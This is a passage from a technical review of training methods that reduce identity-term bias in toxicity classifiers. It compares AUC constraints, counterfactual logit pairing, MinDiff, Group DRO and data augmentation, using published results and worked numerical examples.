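Narasimhan and colleagues tested all these methods on 127,820 Wikipedia comments, using half for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. They trained the same kind of convolutional network that Dixon and colleagues had used. For the constraint and the worst-case objective, they saved 100 copies of the network during training and reduced them to a small mixture.

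They also tried Kallus and Zhou's post-processing method, which leaves the trained network unchanged and passes its scores through an S-shaped curve. Applying the same rising curve to every score would keep the comments in the same order, so the method has to treat the two groups differently. A site would therefore need to check each new comment for the identity term before scoring it.

| Method | AUC | Cross-group gap |
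|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Balanced pair weights | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Post-processing | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Correlation penalty | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Constraint | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case objective | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Simple weighting did almost as well as the constraint. The gap was 0.014 with balanced weights and 0.010 with the constraint, but the constraint slightly lowered the AUC. The difference between the gaps is too small to matter. By the percentages above, the test set contained only about 70 harmless comments with "gay". If the score of one of these fell from above half of the toxic background comments to below all of them, BPSN AUC would rise by 0.007, which is more than the difference between the two methods.

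Balanced weights probably worked well because the bias against "gay" comes largely from unequal label proportions, which the weights correct. The weights did much worse on the simulated data and the expert rankings, where the bias had other causes. On the expert rankings, the constraint reduced the gap from 0.96 to 0.10, and the correlation penalty reduced it to 0.09. A developer could therefore start with balanced weights and try a constraint if a large gap remains.

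The table shows that the overall AUC fell by 0.03 with the worst-case objective. Pairs that involve "gay" make up only about 3% of all pairs, so even a drop of 0.10 in BNSP AUC would lower the overall AUC by just 0.003. The network must therefore also have become worse at ranking comments that don't contain the word. One possible reason is that this objective depends only on the smallest of the three AUCs. If BPSN AUC can't get past 0.94, keeping the overall AUC at 0.97 rather than 0.94 doesn't improve the objective.

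The experiment used a single random split of the data, and the researchers don't report how much the results vary between training runs. They also don't report false positive rates, so we don't know how many harmless comments with "gay" each method would keep from being removed at a given threshold. A high share of the comments with "gay" are toxic, which makes the word a favourable case for balanced weights, and the results might differ for "black" or "Muslim".

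### Two later algorithms

Yang and colleagues extend the worst-case objective to all four cells. They argue that equal cross-group AUCs aren't enough. If both are 0.60 while both within-group AUCs are 0.80, the classifier meets the cross-group requirement but is much less reliable when it compares people from different groups.

Their algorithm uses pairwise binary cross-entropy and updates the weight λ of each cell after every batch:

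new λ = λ · e^(η · R) / (sum of λ · e^(η · R) over all four cells)

where R is the cell's average loss and η is a step size. The eight-comment example has average losses of 0.37 for BPSN pairs, 0.17 within the subgroup, 0.07 within the background and 0.03 for BNSP pairs. Starting from equal weights of 0.25 with η = 1, one update raises the BPSN weight to 0.31 and lowers the BNSP weight to 0.22. If the losses stayed the same, the BPSN weight would reach 0.82 after ten updates. In practice the losses change, because the model is learning at the same time.

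The algorithm starts each cell's weight at its natural share of pairs. For "gay" on Wikipedia, BPSN pairs would start at about 0.2%, so with these losses their weight would take about 20 updates to match that of the background pairs. With the small step sizes common in practice, it would take many more.

Yang and colleagues prove that, even for neural networks, the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the model no longer reduce the worst loss. The guarantee is weak in practice because the number of steps grows with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted error could take 256 times as many steps.

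They tested the algorithm on four datasets about income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit default, but not on text. Its AUC was more than 99% of that from ordinary training on two datasets and slightly higher than ordinary training on the other two. The ratio of the lowest cell to the highest was between 0.86 and 0.97. For a method that penalised only the cross-group gap, the ratio was between 0.84 and 0.95. On individual datasets, the two methods differed by about as much as results varied between runs.

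Noisy labels could cause problems for this approach on toxic comments. If raters disagree more on comments about one group, that group's loss may stay high however well the classifier learns. The algorithm would then keep shifting weight toward that group's pairs and away from the others.

Yao and colleagues return to constraints, but use the square loss so that training can process one example at a time. They tested linear models and small neural networks on data about income, bank marketing and reoffending, so their method hasn't been tried on text either. It usually gave a better balance between AUC and fairness than the two-player method, the correlation penalty and post-processing, but not on the bank data when the permitted gap was very small. The researchers suspect that the square loss approximated the AUCs poorly there, so they had to set a stricter limit than they wanted, which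 hurt accuracy.

The method may save only a little computation for a toxicity classifier, because comparing scores takes much less computation than producing them. It would be more useful when comments arrive one at a time and the classifier has to keep learning from them.

### When the group labels are wrong

All these methods require knowing which comments mention the group. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* examines what happens when this information is unreliable. It requires every cell's AUC to be no higher than the overall AUC. Since the overall AUC is a weighted average of the cell AUCs, meeting this requirement exactly makes all the cell AUCs equal.

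If some group labels are wrong, the constraint applies to the wrong pairs. Let γ be the largest share, across all cells, of pairs with at least one wrong group label. The paper proves that, if labelling errors don't change how common each combination of groups is, each cell's true difference from the overall AUC is within γ of the measured difference. For example, suppose 10% of the harmless comments in the BPSN cell don't really mention the group, and 1% of the toxic background comments do. About 11% of the pairs are then wrong, so a classifier with a measured difference of zero could have a true difference of up to 0.11.

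To protect against such errors, the method adds another player to the game. This player can move a share γ of the weight in each cell from some pairs to others, and it chooses the change that makes the constraint hardest to satisfy. If γ is large enough, a model that still meets the constraint after this change also meets it for the true groups. A larger γ protects against more errors but gives the model less freedom to rank accurately.

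The requirement is weak for rare groups because it only limits how far a cell can rise above the overall AUC. In the Wikipedia data, BPSN pairs for "gay" are about 0.2% of all pairs. If the other three cells were each 0.001 above the overall AUC, BPSN AUC could be about 0.45 below it. A training run that very nearly met the requirement could therefore still leave severe bias against harmless mentions. Limiting the difference in both directions would be safer.

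The researchers tested the method on three of the same kinds of tabular data, after flipping between 10% and 50% of the group labels. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any cell's AUC and the overall AUC. The table shows the results for the income data, where the groups are men and women.

| Group labels flipped | Ordinary AUC training | Yang and colleagues | Robust method |
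|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| 30% | 0.080 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.032 |

The robust method had the smallest difference in every row, but its advantage was small. In the last row, half the group labels were flipped at random. With two groups, this leaves no information about who belongs to which group, yet Yang and colleagues' algorithm still had about half the unfairness of ordinary training. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the group labels, such as differences in how the models were trained.

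The second test was on detecting faked videos of faces. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* estimates that about 2% of the gender labels are wrong, after using CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to check whether each face matched its label. With one type of network, the largest difference was 0.009, compared with 0.011 for the best existing method and 0.030 for ordinary training. On videos from a different dataset, the figures were 0.073, 0.141 and 0.148, in the same order. But nobody can verify the gender of a generated face, so these results depend on uncertain labels too.

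The method has not been tested on text, and identity labels on comments have different kinds of errors. Word lists make systematic mistakes that change the apparent size of the group, which breaks the assumption behind the estimate of γ. In the TensorFlow tutorial, most comments counted as being about gender identity may be false matches. If so, γ would be close to 1 and the guarantee would be meaningless.

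Matching errors can also distort balanced weights. The formula gives a weight of about 5.7 for the tutorial's list of sexuality terms. False matches such as "straightforward" make this weight too small for the real mentions and give extra weight to comments that have nothing to do with sexuality.

Human labels reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Civil Comments records the share of raters who thought a comment mentioned an identity, so a developer has to decide whether a comment with a share of 0.4 belongs to the subgroup or the background. To check these decisions, the developer could have people review a sample from each cell and count the wrong labels. Toxic and harmless comments should be sampled separately, because raters or word lists may miss a group more often when the abuse is indirect.

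## Losses that pull the scores of matched comments or groups together

A ranking loss trains a classifier to score a toxic comment above a harmless one. Another family of losses penalises any difference in score between comments that should score the same. Some of these losses compare two versions of one comment, such as "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". Others compare the scores of all the harmless comments about one group with those of all the harmless comments about another.

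### Counterfactual logit pairing

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of a comment that differ only in the identity term. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed a loss for such pairs called counterfactual logit pairing. It needs a list of identity terms. When a training comment contains a term from the list, the algorithm replaces it with another one at random and scores both versions. It then adds the difference between the two logits to the usual loss:

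L = L_point + λ · average of |z − z′|

where z is the logit of the original comment, z′ is the logit of the swapped version and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without this penalty, the classifier that Garg and colleagues trained gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The logits are 3.89 and −3.89, a difference of 7.78. The penalty pushes the higher logit down and the lower one up, each with strength λ regardless of the size of the difference. If the sentence about gay people is the original, binary cross-entropy adds 0.98 to the downward push on its logit. With λ = 1, one step of size 0.5 changes the logits to 2.90 and −3.39.

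This step slightly raises the toxicity score of the harmless sentence about straight people. In a classifier that gives each identity term its own weight, the penalty is the difference between two weights, so it is zero whenever they are equal, even if both are high. Only the pointwise loss keeps the shared weight down. With λ = 5, both sentences ended up with a score of 0.14, which is much better for one of them and slightly worse for the other.

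### The experiment with 50 identity terms

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used the 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues, with 35 for training and the other 15, including three two-word phrases, only for testing. They trained every model ten times and averaged the results. Because few Wikipedia comments mention identities, they measured bias on a private set of comments from another forum.

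Their main measure, the counterfactual gap, is the average absolute difference between a comment's toxicity score and the scores of its swapped versions. They calculated it on comments of at most ten words, where a swap is more likely to make sense. The last two columns of the table show the average difference in error rates between two identity terms at a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Gap, harmless comments | Gap, toxic comments | Gap, harmless comments with unseen terms | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in false negative rates |
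|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gap for the identity terms used in training but helped much less with unseen terms. A developer therefore can't rely on a short list of terms to protect groups missing from it.

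Overall AUC was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every model, so the correction had little effect on that measure. Among comments that mention identities, however, the corrected classifiers flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones, and with λ of 1 or more the false negative rates also became less equal. A weak penalty of 0.05 was the only setting in the table that improved every column.

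Garg and colleagues looked at the toxic comments on which the uncorrected model and the λ = 5 model disagreed. The λ = 5 model missed 83 that the uncorrected model had caught, and caught 20 that the uncorrected model had missed. Of the 83, 27 were toxic because of the particular group they named. The uncorrected model may have caught some of the other 56 only because the identity term raised their scores.

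### A replication at Carleton College

Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues repeated the experiment at Carleton College in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*. They trained on the same Wikipedia data but had to guess many details of the network, and they replaced the private test set with Civil Comments. The table compares the counterfactual gaps on harmless text.

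| Model | Real comments, original | Real comments, replication | Template sentences, original | Template sentences, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.064 | 0.180 | 0.239 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.171 |
| λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.102 |
| λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.041 |

The gaps shrank in both experiments, but less in the replication, where the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught also fell much more sharply as λ rose. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the model with the strongest penalty had a small gap mainly because it classified most comments as non-toxic. They suggested that moving from Wikipedia to Civil Comments made the loss worse. But the original experiment also changed datasets between training and testing, so this can't be the whole explanation unless Civil Comments is an unusually hard test.

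A classifier that gives every comment the same score has a counterfactual gap of zero. To guard against this solution, it is more informative to report the gap alongside the false negative rate for comments that mention each group than to count the pairs in which the classifier gets both versions right. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that this count adds little information beyond the classifier's accuracy on the original comments and on the edited versions. On published counterfactual pairs, the share with two correct answers was always within 0.008 of the product of those accuracies. For example, one model was right on 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions. It was right on both in 87.7% of pairs, compared with the 87.9% expected if its errors were independent.

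### Deleting the term instead of swapping it

Google's software library for reducing bias includes a version of the loss that removes identity terms. For example, "I am a gay man" becomes "I am a man", and the penalty is the squared difference between the model's outputs for the two sentences. This compares the term's weight with zero instead of with another term's weight, so the loss penalizes the weights even when they are all equally high.

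TensorFlow's guide applies counterfactual logit pairing to Civil Comments with a list of about 50 words, mostly gender terms. Before the loss was added, deleting these words changed the classifier's decision on about 13% of comments about women and 14% of comments about men. Afterwards, the rates were about 1.3% and 1.4%. The guide gives no false negative rates for the corrected model. Its accuracy during training was 92.7%, while a classifier that flagged nothing would get about 92% on this dataset, so its decisions could be changing less often partly because it flags very few comments.

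Deletion can also produce nonsense. The list includes "he" and "brother", so "He is my brother" becomes "is my". Radharapu (2023), in the post *Counterfactual Logit Pairing*, recommends grammatical rewrites over simple word matching. Radharapu also notes that the penalty needs no toxicity labels, because it only compares the model's outputs. A site could therefore apply it to its own unlabelled comments.

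### When swapping the term changes the meaning

"That's so gay" uses an identity term as an insult, but "That's so straight" doesn't. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A loss that forces their scores together makes the classifier miss the insult or flag the harmless version. Stereotypes cause the same problem, because a sentence that repeats a slander about one group may be merely odd when it is about another.

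Garg and colleagues tried to avoid pairs whose correct labels differ by applying the penalty only to comments that raters had labelled non-toxic. Suppose a sentence is toxic with one of the 35 training terms and harmless with the other 34. Every swap changes the correct label if the training data contains the toxic version, but only one swap in 34 does if it contains a harmless version. The rule still misses some of these pairs, since a harmless comment about "black power" can become one about "white power".

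Restricting the penalty to harmless comments hardly protected toxic ones. With λ = 1, the counterfactual gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029, even though the penalty was never applied to them. The network's first layer turns each word into a list of numbers, and later layers receive only those numbers. Training on harmless pairs made the lists for different identity terms nearly the same. Their average similarity was 0.81 with λ = 5, compared with 0.25 in the uncorrected model, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. As a result, the network can barely distinguish "gay" from "straight" in any comment, including an insult.

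### Choosing pairs with a language model

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) instead selects pairs one sentence at a time. It uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate the likelihood of each version of a sentence, and keeps a swap only if the new version is at least as likely as the original. For example, "Hispanics" is a plausible replacement for "Mexicans" in a sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, but "women" is not.

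They fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab and Stormfront, two sites with a lot of hate speech. F1 in the table combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the false positive rate across identity terms, measured on harmless sentences from the New York Times.

| Pairs used in training | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Spread, Gab | Spread, Stormfront |
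|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 78.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| All swaps, harmless posts only | 70.0 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Swaps that GPT-2 finds likely | 73.3 | 82.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Swaps with random words | 66.5 | 80.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The filtered pairs gave the best F1 on both datasets. But random words reduced the spread about as much, so the filter's main benefit is preserving accuracy. The filter is also a rough guide to meaning. When the researchers compared two possible swaps themselves, they agreed with the filter's choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

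The method may work less well in other languages. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) found that it accepted ungrammatical Dutch sentences and a version of "coming out as female" with "young" in place of "female".

### Asking people which pairs deserve equal treatment

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, used human judgement to choose the pairs. They created 100,000 pairs from Civil Comments. Some came from word lists, some from a model trained to rewrite mentions of one group as mentions of another, and some from the language model GPT-3. Crowd workers then judged whether a moderation system should treat the two comments in a pair alike.

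For swaps between men and women, Christians and Muslims, or Black and White people, a majority agreed in 94% to 98% of pairs, depending on how the researchers generated the pairs. In a test set covering more groups, a majority agreed in 79%. One common problem was replacing "boys" or "man" with an identity term. For example, "You boys don't go fishing" is neutral, but "You Hindus don't go fishing" can sound mocking.

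Since workers couldn't judge every pair, the researchers trained a classifier on 5,490 of the workers' judgements and used it to filter the rest. The table compares toxicity classifiers trained with counterfactual logit pairing on different sets of pairs. The last column is the share of test pairs in which both comments got the same verdict, counting only pairs that people said deserve equal treatment.

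| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Swaps from the list of 50 terms | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Swaps from a longer word list | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| All generated pairs | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Generated pairs after filtering | 85.9% | 97.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using more varied pairs. The difference between the last two rows is within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter helped. The filter was too weak to change much. It caught only 29% of the pairs that people thought deserved different treatment, and it wrongly removed about 4.5% of the others. If 21% of the pairs are unsuitable before filtering, about 17% still are afterward.

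Filtering helped when the researchers added 10,000 bad pairs, each matching a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one. Balanced accuracy was 71.1% without the filter and 79.3% with it, although the unfiltered result varied widely between runs. Human filtering may therefore be worth the effort when a developer has reason to distrust the pairs, but ordinary swaps on Civil Comments seem good enough without it.

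The experiment also shows how narrow a word list can be. A classifier trained with the 50 terms classified both comments the same way in 98.3% of new pairs made from that list, but in only 86.3% of pairs from the rewriting model. Training on the rewritten pairs gave about 95% on both. Language models now make such rewrites easy to produce. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) prompts a model to write a sentence with the same intent and a different gender identity. The examples in its prompts include threats as well as harmless statements.

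### Searching for the worst change

A random swap may happen to be one that the classifier already handles well. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, instead look for the change that affects the classifier most:

1. Turn each comment into a list of numbers with BERT.
2. Compare swapped versions of comments to learn which directions in this space correspond to a change of identity term.
3. Define a distance that ignores movement in those directions, so that swapped versions count as close together.
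4. For each training comment, search for a nearby point at which the classifier's output is as different as possible.
5. Penalise that difference, and repeat from step 4 as the classifier changes.

The search can alter comments that contain none of the listed words, which counterfactual logit pairing can't do. Yurochkin and Sun tested both methods on toxic comments, using 25 randomly chosen terms for training and all 50 for testing. Consistency in the table is the share of comments that get the same label with every term.

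| Method | Balanced accuracy | Counterfactual gap | Consistency | Spread of accuracy across nine groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.7% | 0.072 | 62.1% | 0.081 |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | 79.5% | 0.032 | 76.3% | 0.056 |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 0.029 | 77.3% | 0.052 |

SenSeI did slightly better than counterfactual logit pairing on every fairness measure and slightly worse on accuracy, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. For this task, the simpler random swap gives nearly the same result. Even with SenSeI, almost a quarter of comments got a different classification for at least one of the 50 terms.

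### MinDiff: matching the scores of two groups

Counterfactual pairs require a suitable replacement for the identity term. MinDiff, a method from Google, avoids this by comparing real, harmless comments about two groups. It penalises differences between the distributions of the two groups' scores. If the distributions are the same, both groups have the same false positive rate at every threshold.

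The first version penalised the correlation between a harmless item's score and its group. Beutel, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) on a classifier that enforces one of Google's product policies. The groups were made up of users, rather than being groups mentioned in a text. For one group, the false positive rate fell from 1.44 times that of other users to 1.05 times. For a second group, the ratio improved to 1.11, but the group's own false positive rate did not fall, so its members were no less likely to have an acceptable item removed.

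Like the correlation penalty on pairs, this penalty compares only averages, so two groups with the same average score can still have different false positive rates. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces the correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions.

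### Maximum mean discrepancy on a small batch

MMD uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two scores are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(p, q) = e^(−(p − q)² / l²)

It equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width l determines how quickly it falls. For groups A and B,

MMD = average k within A + average k within B − 2 · average k between A and B

where the averages within a group include each score paired with itself. If the groups have the same distribution, scores are as close between groups as within them, and MMD is near zero. The full loss is

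L = L_point + λ · MMD

In the eight-comment example from the section on AUC, the two harmless background comments score 0.1 and 0.2, and the two harmless subgroup comments score 0.3 and 0.7. With l = 0.1, the average kernel value is 0.68 within the background, 0.50 within the subgroup and 0.10 between them, so MMD is 0.99. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes each score, and in which direction.

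| Harmless comment | Score | Push with l = 0.1 | Push with l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1 | down, 3.3 | up, 0.9 |
| Background | 0.2 | up, 7.4 | up, 1.5 |
| Subgroup | 0.3 | down, 4.0 | down, 1.9 |
| Subgroup | 0.7 | almost none | down, 0.5 |

The narrow kernel barely moves the score of the comment that most needs correcting, because that score is too far from all the others. The wider kernel moves both subgroup scores down and both background scores up. Real batches contain more comments, with fewer gaps between scores, but a harmless comment with an unusually high score can still be isolated. Prost and colleagues found that widths between 0.1 and 0.5 gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy on census data, and suggest choosing a width close to the standard deviation of the scores.

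The pushes in each column add up to zero, apart from rounding, so MinDiff can reduce the difference as easily by raising harmless background scores as by lowering harmless subgroup scores. Only the pointwise loss pushes both sets of scores down, as in counterfactual logit pairing.

### Results with MinDiff

On the census data, where the task was to predict high incomes, Prost and colleagues compared the two penalties over a range of strengths. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.5% and the false positive rates of men and women differed by 0.12. MMD reduced the difference to less than 0.01 with accuracy still above 83%. The correlation penalty never reduced it below 0.02, and its strongest settings lowered accuracy to about 65%. On a Google classifier in commercial use, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD.

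MMD can also replace the correlation in the pairwise penalty for recommender systems described in the previous section. In a live recommender system, the correlation version reduced the gap in ranking accuracy by 60%, and MMD reduced the remaining gap by 65%.

The published test closest to identity-term bias is a tutorial, *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (Misherghi and Greenspan, 2020). Misherghi and Greenspan trained a small network on Civil Comments and used MinDiff to match the scores of harmless comments about Jews and Muslims to those of harmless comments about Christians. The difference in false positive rates between the group with the highest rate and Christians fell from 0.024 to 0.006. They lowered the threshold from 0.45 to 0.40 for the new model to keep the overall false positive rate about the same. This makes the comparison fairer, because a penalty that lowers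 all scores would otherwise seem to help just because the model flagged fewer comments. The result shows that MinDiff can work on toxic comments, but they didn't tune the model or report false negative rates, so it's unclear whether the new model misses more toxic comments.

*Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (2023) applied faster variants of MinDiff to a Google system that combines several policy classifiers, because ordinary MinDiff was too slow at that scale. The ratio of the minority's false positive rate to the baseline fell by about a third for one group and a fifth for another. Average precision-recall performance fell by about 4%.

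### When the penalty stops working

MinDiff needs enough comments with group labels. Misherghi and Greenspan recommend at least 5,000 harmless comments in each group being compared, though one of their own two minority groups had only 3,906. In *FRAPPE* (2023), when only 0.1% of the census data had group labels, the difference in false positive rates vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data. The model had learned to treat only the few dozen labelled people equally, and this did not carry over to the rest of their groups.

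Large models can cause a similar failure even with plenty of labels. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) tested MinDiff on photographs of celebrities. In a small network, MinDiff reduced the difference in false negative rates from 48% to 37%. In networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly, it had almost no effect. This is a concern for toxicity classifiers built on large language models. If a classifier has memorised its harmless training comments and scores them all near zero, the two distributions already match and the penalty has nothing to correct.

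Some differences between groups may also be legitimate. Beutel and colleagues found that acceptable items from one group were more often borderline, with raters less sure that they followed the policy. Matching the distributions would force the classifier to ignore this difference. They propose comparing false positive rates only between items with similar average ratings. Civil Comments would allow the same approach because it records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. A developer could match harmless comments only when the same share of raters, such as 40% or none, called them toxic. Each comparison would then use fewer comments.

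### What each loss needs and corrects

| Loss | What the penalty needs | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual logit pairing | A word list or generated pairs | Different scores for the same sentence about different groups | Bias from other words associated with a group |
| SenSeI | A word list and a way to represent comments as numbers | The same differences, including some in comments without listed words | Bias unlike anything the swaps reveal |
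| MinDiff on harmless comments | Toxicity labels and group labels | Unequal false positive rates, whatever their cause | Missed abuse |
| Ranking pairs | Toxicity labels and group labels | Harmless mentions above insults, or abuse below harmless comments | Scores that are too high or low overall |

Equal treatment of swapped sentences doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" doesn't train the classifier on the word "temple". If "temple" raises the score, harmless comments about Jews may still have a higher false positive rate. MinDiff can correct this because its comparison uses real comments about Jews, which contain the words that usually appear in such comments.

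The reverse can also happen. If harmless comments about gay people are politer than other harmless comments, a classifier can raise the score of every comment containing "gay" and the two score distributions can still match. MinDiff would not penalize this classifier, even though it would score "I am a gay man" higher than "I am a straight man".

Labelling errors affect the two methods differently. If raters wrongly label a harmless comment about Muslims as toxic, MinDiff leaves it out of the harmless comments it compares. Counterfactual logit pairing can still compare it with a version that has the identity term swapped, unless the developer restricts the penalty to comments labelled non-toxic.

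To address missed abuse, a developer can also apply MinDiff to toxic comments, which would bring the groups' false negative rates closer together. Counterfactual logit pairing has no equivalent option. It can raise the score of abuse aimed at a group whose name carries a low weight, but it lowers the score of abuse that the classifier detects mainly by the identity term.

Neither method requires toxic comments to score above harmless ones. In the eight-comment example, MMD would fall to zero if the harmless background scores rose from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7, matching the subgroup's harmless scores. BPSN AUC would stay at 0.75, and background AUC would fall from 1 to 0.75. The pointwise loss discourages this outcome, but a ranking loss on BPSN pairs would directly penalise the misranked pair.

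## Methods that need no pairs

Training on pairs adds little computation, but it takes a lot of setup and tuning because it needs batches drawn by group and label, a weight for each kind of pair, and a correction to the pointwise loss. Several simpler methods target the same bias by changing the training data or the pointwise loss.

### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text until identity terms no longer signalled toxicity. They took the text from Wikipedia articles because finding and labelling enough new comments with rare terms could have been very expensive. They assumed that article text is harmless, and a check of 1,000 samples found that 99.5% were.

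For each term with a large imbalance, they added enough harmless text to bring the toxic share of comments containing it down to the dataset average within each range of comment lengths. By their percentages, about 370 toxic and 270 harmless training comments contain "gay", so reaching the average for this word alone takes about 3,200 more harmless texts. They added 4,620 texts across all terms.

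They trained the same network ten times each on the original data, the balanced data, and a control dataset with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts.

| Measure | Original data | Random texts added | Balancing texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Total difference in false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
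| Total difference in false negative rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The last two rows show the sum of the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate on the template sentences, apparently across all ten runs. The balancing texts reduced the false-positive total by 29% and the false-negative total by 16%, with almost no change in AUC on ordinary comments. The control shows that extra text alone doesn't help.

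Dixon and colleagues measured the bias only on template sentences. A network could learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedia prose and still flag it in everyday comments. Jigsaw's similar correction to Perspective helped much less on real comments of all lengths.

### Giving single comments more weight

Instead of adding text, a developer can make the existing harmless comments count for more. Reweighting multiplies each comment's binary cross-entropy by a weight α:

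L = average of α · L_comment

The weights can be the same as for balanced pairs, such as 12.4 for harmless Wikipedia comments with "gay". Out of 100 comments with the word, the 45 harmless ones then count as 558. The weighted toxic share is 55/613, or 9%, the same as for comments without the word. A one-word classifier trained this way gives "gay" a weight of zero, as it would with balanced pairs.

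Reweighting is easy to add to ordinary training, but unlike new text, it doesn't show the network any other ways of using the word.

Some versions need no group labels. One of them trains a classifier, gives more weight to the comments it got wrong, and trains again. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test this version on Civil Comments because their BERT classifier misclassified only about 3% of comments, too few for the second round of training to work.

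### Group DRO

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) adjusts group weights during training to reduce the highest group loss. Each group combines an identity and a label, such as harmless comments about Muslims. After every batch, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with a higher loss, using the formula that Yang and colleagues use for kinds of pair.

In the eight-comment example, the average binary cross-entropy is 0.78 for harmless subgroup comments, 0.31 for toxic background comments, 0.16 for harmless background comments and 0.14 for toxic subgroup comments. If all four weights start at 0.25 and the step size is 1, one update raises the weight of the harmless subgroup comments to 0.37.

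Training then pushes harder to lower the score of the harmless subgroup comment, which is 0.7. The toxic background comment scores 0.6 and should rank higher, but training pushes less to raise its score because the weight of that comment's group falls to 0.23. A loss on BPSN pairs would lower the first score and raise the second. The advantage of Group DRO is that it depends on the scores themselves, so it penalises a classifier that ranks comments well but scores all of them too high.

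### Constraints on false positive rates

If a site already knows its threshold, the developer can limit false positives directly:

minimise L_point, subject to a false positive rate of at most 5% for every subgroup

For the site in the first section, which has 50 harmless comments about gay people, this would allow two false positives instead of 12. The two-player method for AUC constraints also works here. While a subgroup's false positive rate is above the limit, its multiplier rises, and training more strongly lowers the scores of harmless comments about that group.

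A ranking loss can't guarantee a limit like this. But the limit applies only to the threshold used in training, so a site that later lowers its threshold may exceed it. A classifier can also meet the limit by giving lower scores to all comments about a group, including abusive ones. The developer would need a second constraint, on false negatives, to prevent this.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

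Counterfactual data augmentation swaps identity terms, as counterfactual logit pairing does. It adds the new versions to the training data with their original labels instead of penalising differences between scores, so the loss function stays the same. Bauer and colleagues generated Dutch versions using a large language model, a test of sentence likelihood and manual substitutions. They considered some groups, such as Sikhs, irrelevant to hate speech in Dutch society, so developers can't simply translate an English word list.

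Suppose 55 of 100 comments with "gay" are toxic, but only 5 of 100 comments with "straight" are. If the developer adds a copy of each comment with the two words swapped, each word appears in 200 comments, of which 60 are toxic, so the training data no longer links one word to toxicity more than the other.

But both words now have a toxic share of 30%. If the background share is 9%, both still predict toxicity, and "straight" predicts it more strongly than before. Augmentation can therefore make a classifier treat groups alike and still score harmless mentions of all of them too high. A measure that compares only swapped sentences would not detect this, but BPSN AUC could.

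### Group Accuracy Parity

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, propose a loss that aims for equal accuracy on two groups. It calculates the cross-entropy for each group, giving more weight to the rarer label, and squares the difference:

L_parity = (L_A − L_B)²

In the eight-comment example, where both labels are equally common, the average loss is 0.46 for the subgroup and 0.24 for the background, so L_parity is about 0.05. Training can reduce it by improving the worse group or by making the better one worse. The developer therefore combines it with a loss for overall accuracy:

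L = α · L_accuracy + (1 − α) · L_parity

where α is between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues also train a second network that produces classifier weights for any α, so a developer can compare different trade-offs before choosing one.

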